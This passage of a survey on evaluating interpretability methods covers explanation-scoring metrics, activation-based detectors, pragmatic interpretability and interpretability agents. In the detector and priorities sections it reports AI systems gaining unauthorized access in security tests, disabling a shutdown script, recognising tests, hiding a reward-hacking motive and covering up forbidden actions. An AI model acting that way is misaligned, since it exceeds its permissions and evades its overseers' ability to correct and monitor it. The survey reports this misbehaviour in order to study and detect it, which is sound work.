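Some later methods therefore use the output as well. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues added the feature's effect on the model's next-token predictions to its description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried to avoid having a language model write the descriptions, because its explanations depend on the prompt and the choice of texts, and are sometimes as empty as "variety of words on variety of topics". Their method calculates from the weights which tokens should activate a feature, then checks the extreme cases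 by running each one through the network. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were as good as those from earlier methods, or better. They needed a second method, which does use a language model, for features that depend on context. They also used a language model to judge the results.

### Why scores for the same explanation disagree

The same explanation of a neuron can get very different scores on different tests. Suppose a neuron activates on 200 of 10,000 passages, 400 of the 10,000 are French, and the explanation is "French text".

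| | Neuron activates | Neuron does not activate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Not French | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 200 passages that activate the neuron, 150 are French, so the explanation fits 75% of the activations (its recall). But only 150 of the 400 French passages activate the neuron, so the explanation's precision is 37.5%. Anyone who used it to predict activations would be wrong about most French passages.

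Correlation takes both kinds of error into account. If we count each passage simply as activating or not, and as French or not, the formula becomes:

r = (10,000 × 150 − 200 × 400) / √(200 × 9,800 × 400 × 9,600) ≈ 0.52

Suppose a researcher builds a test set from the 200 activating passages and 200 random others. The explanation correctly classifies 75% of the first group and 97.4% of the second, so its accuracy is about 86%. It scores this well because the test set leaves out most of its mistakes. The full collection has 250 French passages that do not activate the neuron, but a random sample of 200 from the 9,800 non-activating passages will include only about five of them. About 97% of the French passages in the test set activate the neuron, compared with 37.5% in the full collection. The correlation also rises, to 0.74.

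Someone who reads only the top 20 examples may get an even better impression of the explanation. If the neuron activates more weakly on the 50 passages that are not French, all 20 could be French, and the explanation would look perfect.

Accuracy on all 10,000 passages is also unhelpful. It is 97% because the explanation is right about the 9,550 passages that are neither French nor activating. Always predicting that the neuron doesn't activate would be 98% accurate.

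Oikarinen and colleagues turned this problem into two tests for the metrics themselves. They begin with the correct labels for a concept, such as which passages are French. In one test, they remove half of the labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the other, they add as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, as if it were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. Here is what happens, on average, in the French example:

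| Metric | Original labels | Half removed | Same number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 37.5% | 76% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 37.5% | 19% |
| Accuracy on all passages | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on equal groups | 86% | 68% | 85% |
| Correlation on all passages | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Recall rises slightly when the explanation becomes too broad, and accuracy on all passages rises when it becomes too narrow. Accuracy on equal groups barely changes when half of the labels are wrong. Of these metrics, only correlation falls clearly both when the explanation becomes too broad and when it becomes too narrow.

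Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 metrics on neurons from image and language models. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for these real neurons and for idealized ones that matched a concept perfectly. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1 and intersection over union, which both combine precision and recall. Recall never fell when the researchers added wrong labels. This is a serious problem for studies that ask people whether an explanation fits the top-activating examples, because those studies measure only recall. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, fell for only 54% of neurons in that test.

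Correlation passed on the full data but failed with top-and-random sampling, where its score dropped for only 60% of neurons after the researchers added wrong labels. The sampling that makes simulation practical therefore makes it poor at catching explanations that are too broad. The metrics failed mostly on rare concepts, and SAE features are rare by design. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the test with added labels.

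Random labels are artificial mistakes, so the team repeated the test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They also used neurons with a known function to test how reliably each metric scored correct explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88 on full data and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. The rank correlation that Bricken and colleagues used for SAE features, also with top-and-random sampling, got 0.34.

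### Explanations with high scores and many errors

GPT-4's explanations had this weakness. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. More than 95% of the sentences passed a manual check, and the researchers removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

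On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit. For instance, a neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The explanations did contain information about their neurons, since a score combining the two percentages was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when explanations were paired with random neurons. Explanations that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), though all 300 of its scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relation harder to detect.

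Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the mistake only if one of its texts contains "2001". The five top-activating texts were selected for "2000", so "2001" would have to appear in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

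Their own test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had said only that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior. The results also depend on how one reads the explanations, many of which are vague. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to", and another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks.

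In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's output. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose the neurons using GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how strongly the neurons activated on the relevant words.

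On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had no more effect than random ones. The simple measure did much better, so at least the first layer contained groups of neurons that mattered and that the explanations failed to pick out. But these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers never found a task where replacing a single neuron changed the answer, so even an accurate explanation of one neuron might have failed this test.

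### High scores without a trained network or an explanation

A score also needs a null baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two kinds of SAE got similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the SAE itself random feature directions.

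A likely reason is that text itself has patterns. Even a network with random weights turns each token into a particular set of numbers, so an SAE can find a feature that activates whenever the token is "Paris". The explanation "the word Paris" is then correct and should get a high score, even though training did not produce the feature. The outline of the bird in the saliency maps remained visible with random weights for a similar reason. A high score can therefore be good evidence for an explanation without being evidence that the network learned the concept. To show that it did, researchers have to compare the score with that of a random network.

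Chen found a different problem, in the way software builds the tests. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. A typical test of a feature in GPT-2 has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not, each 17 tokens long. The software marks tokens differently in the two groups:

- In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
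- In a non-activating passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens have any activation at all in the average activating passage.

Non-activating passages get more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, because more tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the peak. This makes it possible to answer correctly without reading the passage or the explanation. Chen wrote a rule that takes the number of marks in the non-activating passages as input and answers no to any passage with that many. On 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that took the test as intended. A second rule works without that number and answers no to the passages with the most marks. It got 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models, but had no clear advantage in a small set of tests on a Gemma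 model.

Simulation data can have similar flaws. Neuronpedia centers most of its GPT-2 passages on the strongest activation, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.73. In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top-activating texts would have given 0.23, although GPT-4 did not know which texts those were. An explanation can therefore score well by identifying the right texts, even if it doesn't help predict which of their tokens activate the neuron.

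None of this proves that the language models used these shortcuts. When Chen changed the marks so that counting them was useless, the rule's accuracy dropped to chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B did not change. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied partly on position. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, though those passages may have been harder.

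Chen also tested whether the flaws change which features score higher than others, and found no evidence that they do. But the test was weak: when Chen deliberately added a position cue to half of the features, it did not flag a problem in any of the 200 trials. Published rankings of features or SAEs may therefore be right, but a balanced accuracy of 84% is not evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation gets 97%.

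One simple way to check whether a scoring model uses an explanation is to give it the wrong one. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on passages cut at random points. The average correlation was 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so Jev must have used the explanations. Other details of the procedure can also affect the result. Chen cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that the scoring software's settings changed scores more than the SAE's design did.

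### What human raters need

People could in principle check all these scores, but most studies show paid online raters the top-activating images and ask whether the explanation fits, which again measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the full correlation from human ratings.

Explanations can be scored by having people label every image in the collection, but this costs about $600 per explanation for 50,000 images and gives bad results for rare concepts because raters make mistakes. In a trial with known answers, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, one rater labeling the 10,000 passages in the French example would correctly mark 308 of the 400 French passages as French, but would also mark about 2,200 others. The correlation would drop from 0.52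 to about 0.13, even though the explanation had not changed.

The team reduced the cost by choosing the images more carefully, which cut the number needed by a factor of about 13. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to estimate roughly which images contain the concept. Raters then mostly see images that probably have a large effect on the correlation, such as those that activate the neuron strongly and seem to contain the concept. To avoid the bias of top-and-random sampling, the calculation weights each image in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen.

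To account for raters' mistakes, they used Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with how common the concept is. Suppose the concept appears in 5% of images and three raters, each wrong 23% of the time, look at one image. If two of them say the concept is there, a majority vote would count it as present, but the probability is only 15%. If all three say so, the probability is about 66%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. The results were most accurate when the team used SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior probability.

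With both improvements, the main study cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. It covered five methods of writing explanations and 200 neurons from two image models, with 180 images per neuron and three ratings per image. *Beyond Top Activations* still puts the expected error at 20% to 25% of the true correlation, so the results are better for comparing methods than for judging a single neuron.

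The best of the five methods, Linear Explanations, produced explanations with an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only method designed to account for the whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because these methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce explanations that are too specific.

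Without human raters, SigLIP had an error only about 15% higher than the human study's, which suggests that automated scoring can often replace people. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports that SigLIP and the human raters ranked the methods in the same order. But SigLIP had helped choose the images and supplied the prior probabilities, so some agreement was built in. When the team left out SigLIP's probabilities, Linear Explanations still ranked first for both models, but for one model, a method that SigLIP had ranked fourth of five rose to second. The earlier version also estimated the raters' error rate at 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. Raters without special training may do worse on technical concepts.

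### Coverage, repeatability and cost

Automated scoring lets researchers evaluate explanations across a whole network, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. Researchers can then sort the explanations by score and inspect by hand the most promising cases or those with poor explanations. With so many scores, some will be high by chance, so researchers need to apply a statistical correction.

A machine's work is also easier to check than a person's impression of a page of examples, because it leaves a record. OpenAI released its explanations, scores and code, so Huang and colleagues could test a random sample of the best results within months. Chen could recalculate the accuracy of about a thousand fuzzing tests from the stored answers, and rerun the software to see where it had put the marks. But a test can be repeated exactly only while the model is available. Google had retired Gemini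 2.0 Flash by the time Chen wanted to repeat the model's tests with different marks, so Chen had to use another model.

The cost has fallen quickly. In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did somewhat better. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. That is about a tenth of a cent per feature with Llama, just over half a cent with Claude, and 13 cents with the earlier methods. Human ratings in the crowdsourced study cost $2.16 per explanation after the fortyfold saving.

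## Detectors and task benchmarks

Automated scoring helps researchers describe features, but people who monitor a deployed model usually already have a property in mind, such as deception, and want to know which of a million conversations show it. Researchers train detectors on the model's activations to find those conversations.

### How to build a detector

The researcher first needs texts labeled 1 if they have the property and 0 if they do not. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 sets of labeled texts. In one set, the label records whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether a tweet expresses happiness. They ran the texts through Gemma 2, a Google language model, and recorded the activations on the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

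The standard detector is a logistic regression. It converts s, the sum of the activations x weighted by w, into a probability p that the text has the property:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and b is −3. Activations of 3 and 1 give s = 2 and a probability of 88%. Activations of 1 and 2 give s = −3 and a probability of 5%.

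Training searches for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible, where y is a text's label:

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The first part grows quickly when the detector gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The second part penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength with λ. The penalty is useful because the detector has a weight for each of a layer's several thousand activations, while Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 texts. With more weights than texts, training without a penalty can almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers therefore have to test a detector on texts held out of training.

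Finally, the researcher picks a threshold, the probability above which the detector flags a text. Kantamneni and colleagues compared detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher probability to a random text with the property than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### False alarms when the property is rare

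Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations have the property, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are true.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, checking all of them will take about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. The reviewer will find one real case every nine hours on average, and may well start dismissing alarms too quickly. An alarm is therefore very weak evidence against any particular conversation, but it is still a good way to decide what to read. A reviewer who picked conversations at random would find one real case in 10,000 instead of about one in 100.

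The usual tests do not reveal this problem. On a test set with 500 conversations of each kind, the same detector would raise 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be true. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of texts with the property only between 5% and 95%, and even 5% is 500 times the share in this example. Their test sets, which averaged 1,945 texts, were also too small to measure very low rates of false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 texts could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million conversations.

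Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the detector misses more cases. The table shows this for the same detector, assuming that its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for conversations with the property and one for the rest.

| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
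| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 0.001% | 38 | 10 | 79% |

This detector's AUC is about 0.998 in every row. The best row depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how many reviewers are available. Particle physicists face a similar choice when they set a trigger, the rule that decides which events an experiment records.

Another option is to check the alarms again automatically before a person sees them. If a second check also catches 95% of real cases and wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones will remain, which a person could read in two days. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag short stories about liars, those false alarms will all get through.

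Companies already work in stages like this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with detectors on activations, followed by three more automated stages and then a human response. Detectors suit the first stage because the model computes its activations anyway, and a weighted sum of them takes almost no extra compute. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its detectors can flag reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating) in real time and at scale.

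Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare a detector's target can be. Anthropic looked for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned the text, not the activations, of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

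The wider scan found all four known incidents again. This is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

### What a detector cannot report

A detector detects only the property in its labels, so a deception detector will miss harmful behaviour that nobody thought to label, unless that behaviour happens to produce similar activations.

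The detector may also learn something narrower than the property the researcher intended, or something that only correlates with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from the Google DeepMind interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every strategic lie.

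Kantamneni and colleagues found a milder case when they built a detector for the phrase "living room" from eight SAE features. One feature responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers changed the language of the test sentences, a detector using only the most relevant feature beat the eight-feature one by 0.024 AUC. They could see what had gone wrong because the features had descriptions, whereas an ordinary detector has thousands of weights on activations without descriptions.

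Methods that need no labels can find things that nobody was looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, without anyone having to train a detector for that property. Training rewards a description only for helping to reconstruct the activation, so a description can be false, and the team therefore checked these cases with other methods.

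Detectors built without labels are usually less accurate than those built with them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

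### The case for judging methods by tasks

A detector can be right or wrong about a text, so researchers can measure how useful it is without agreeing on what a feature is. Nanda and colleagues want to judge all interpretability research in a similar way. In December 2025 they announced that their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". They ask researchers to name a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a proxy task on today's models whose measurable result tracks progress towards that goal.

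Their argument draws on their work with SAEs in 2024. They spent months improving the usual statistics on how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they did not know what use a somewhat smaller error would be. They say they learned far more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar texts, and this was mostly false.

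Kantamneni and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for that. To build a detector from an SAE, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between texts with the property and texts without it, then trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They compared these detectors with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

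They simulated a practitioner choosing among these methods. For each of the 113 properties, they picked the method that did best on validation texts and then measured its AUC on separate test texts. Adding SAE detectors to the options changed the choice for 14 properties and slightly lowered average performance. An extra option can lower performance because a method may do well on the validation texts by luck.

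The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried these too:

- With as few as two training texts, or with the property in anywhere from 5% to 95% of texts, adding SAE detectors brought no meaningful improvement on average.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped, ordinary logistic regression did better than an SAE detector.
- On eight sets of altered texts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, SAE detectors often did worse than logistic regression.

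SAE features are calculated from the same activations, so they contain no extra information about the text. They could help only by making the pattern easier to learn, and they did not do so on these tasks. The main experiments used one Gemma model, and the core results held for a Llama model. The researchers accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. Three of them, including Nanda, later co-wrote the DeepMind post, so the two sources are not independent.

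In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but do worse than simple detectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Nanda and colleagues cite SAEs that revealed a model's hidden goal, and others with features that indicate whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. They cut back their SAE research because these successes did not seem to justify the work going into it.

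Another recommendation is to try the simplest method first. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction.

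In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behavior without needing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

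### Passing a task without understanding

A successful detector shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not whether or how the model uses it. For example, logistic regression might identify front-page headlines from the activations even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its output. To find out whether it does, a researcher must change the activations and see whether the output changes.

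Even then, a task can be easier to pass than it looks. Nanda and colleagues report that several of the directions Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4.5 completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, but did not lead to blackmail in a scenario where other directions did. All of these directions would have passed a proxy task that counted mentions of tests, though they evidently affected the model differently. The 8% also may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests, because the subtraction could itself cause misbehaviour. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

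A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), argues that proxy tasks also influence which research continues. Studying activations takes extra work, but the results have to compete with those of methods that only read a model's outputs. Researchers then keep whatever competes successfully, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The essay proposes committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

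In response to a version of this worry, Nanda and colleagues argue that a proxy task can test understanding. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Using an explanation to predict the effect of a new experiment can also serve as a task. This answers the claim that tasks must be narrow, but researchers still have an incentive to choose easy ones. The post advises researchers to keep asking how a task could fail to measure progress toward the real goal, but it offers no test for detecting that failure.

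The harder problem is thinking of the task. Olah and Jermyn's argument for qualitative research, that a statistic can only help choose among existing ideas, applies here too. The DeepMind team leaves room for open-ended exploration, but aims to see signs of success within two weeks and to find a proxy task at the end. Their post describes a project that would have had trouble meeting these aims. A group supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. The group only then arrived at measurable questions, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. They attribute the group's success partly to good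 judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from its earlier main aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has concentrated more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

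Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the case for relying on the simplest methods, since the DeepMind team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown only because the model had written down the conflict. Lindsey thinks this makes monitoring activations more urgent.

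Detectors are one way to look for reasoning that a model never writes down, but such reasoning is hard to label. If researchers take their labels from what the model writes, they may end up with something like a lie detector that catches only admissions. They can instead train a model to have a known hidden property, but Nanda and colleagues warn that results from such artificial models may not carry over to other models.

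Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic considers its current methods for monitoring activations too unreliable to be the main defence, though they can already catch problems that reading the outputs would miss. Using a detector with many false alarms as a secondary defence is reasonable if something else checks what it flags. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

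Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate the causes of misbehaviour after the fact. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A detector might flag such an episode without identifying its cause. According to Sina, researchers search for the cause by changing the context, rerunning the model, examining its activations and looking for the components responsible. Anthropic has begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which have had early success in locating components linked to alignment problems.

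## AI agents that run the analysis

The language model in an interpretability agent runs experiments through tools. It requests a test, and a program runs the test on the network under study and returns the result. Barez and colleagues list detectors, SAEs and causal interventions among the tools an agent can use. Researchers automated their work in stages, beginning with the search for the relevant parts of a network.

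### From finding components to whole investigations

Many of these studies concern circuits, the subnetworks that perform a particular task. In language models, they consist largely of attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit's components. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes this method as repeatedly removing connections that are irrelevant to the task. People still had to choose the task and work out what each remaining component did.

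In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that chooses its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that in earlier systems, people decided which experiments to run and a language model only interpreted the results. MAIA generates and edits images, observes how a neuron responds and revises its hypothesis. To test the curve detector that responded to photographs of clocks, such an agent could make the clocks square and see whether the activation fell.

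Soon, researchers no longer needed a specialized system. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the state of the field in 2025, Chenhao Tan says that general coding agents such as Claude Code can already look for a circuit when asked.

By 2026, an agent could run a whole audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. The Haiku model's training data described an invented Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent questioned the model, examined its activations and, in some runs, searched its training data. It then submitted a report on the cause of the model's behavior.

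### One agent's loop

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". A supervising model passes it to two other agents, one that searches for features and one that explains them.

The search needs texts sorted into labeled groups. The agent records the strength of every SAE feature on every text and tests whether each feature is stronger in one group than in the others. It corrects for the number of tests, drops small differences and has a language model screen the rest. In a test on five language families, the statistical tests left 8,353 candidates, and the screening kept 69 of them. A large cut makes sense because a feature can differ significantly between groups without being specific to any of them. However, nobody measured how many good features the screening threw away.

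The explaining agent then works on one feature at a time:

1. It reads the feature's top-activating examples and proposes a hypothesis.
2. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the network.
3. It scores each hypothesis on seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It ranks the hypotheses on each metric and averages the ranks.
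4. It looks at the metrics on which the leading hypothesis did worst and writes a revision.
5. It stops when the same hypothesis has stayed on top for consecutive rounds, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new control texts reveal no further counterexamples. Otherwise it stops after a fixed number of rounds.

If two different explanations do about equally well, the agent reports both and labels the feature polysemantic.

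For one feature, the first explanation was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". This left out that the texts were in informal French, a detail that every revision included. Texts for the best revision activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than the controls did, while texts for the first explanation activated it about as much as the controls. But the measurements were noisy. Three other revisions with almost identical wording scored 2.2, 1.4 and −0.7, where a negative score means that the controls activated the feature more.

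Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the agent's first explanation of each feature with up to four revisions and counted how often a revision ranked highest. This happened for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They interpret this as a consistent improvement, but with four revisions and all five explanations equally good, a revision would rank highest 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini result is about that, and the Claude result is 50 features out of 60, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the first explanation ranked highest for 36% of features, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The chance level for revisions is somewhat lower if some loops stopped early, but the comparison still does not establish that refinement helps. The agent had also revised its explanations to do well on the same seven metrics used to rank them.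 A fairer test would compare only the first and last explanations, on new texts.

The evidence for the search agent is better. In a small model trained on Python code, researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The agent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one that responds to both single and double quotes, because it looks only for neurons that distinguish between its groups. It also missed one that involved a kind of activation it did not measure.

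### Systems that turn activations into text

An agent that works with SAE features has to infer each feature's meaning from examples. Some newer systems instead produce a description directly from the activations.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after those the activations were taken from.

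They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of 20 models gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, oracles matched or beat the best methods that only question the model.

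In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of a model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Its developers argue that an NLA's output is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer because the NLA is not asked a question. An oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian might guess from the question, but an NLA that mentions Russian has no such cue.

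The two copies produce nonsense if training starts from scratch, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries that Claude has written of the text before each activation. After that, the only goals are accurate reconstruction and staying close to the starting model's style. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

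A value of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone give 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Telling a reading from a guess

A correct answer from an oracle does not prove that the model had worked out that answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 study of such systems, reconstructed input text almost word for word from the full set of activations. An oracle could therefore recover a film review and judge its sentiment itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound.

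One remedy is to ask about facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues adapted a test by Li and colleagues in which researchers train a model on biographies of invented people, then give it only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". An oracle has to name Maria's favourite food from the model's activations. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low.

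Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can reveal some of this uncertainty. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated estimate, though an oracle could still make the same mistake in all twenty.

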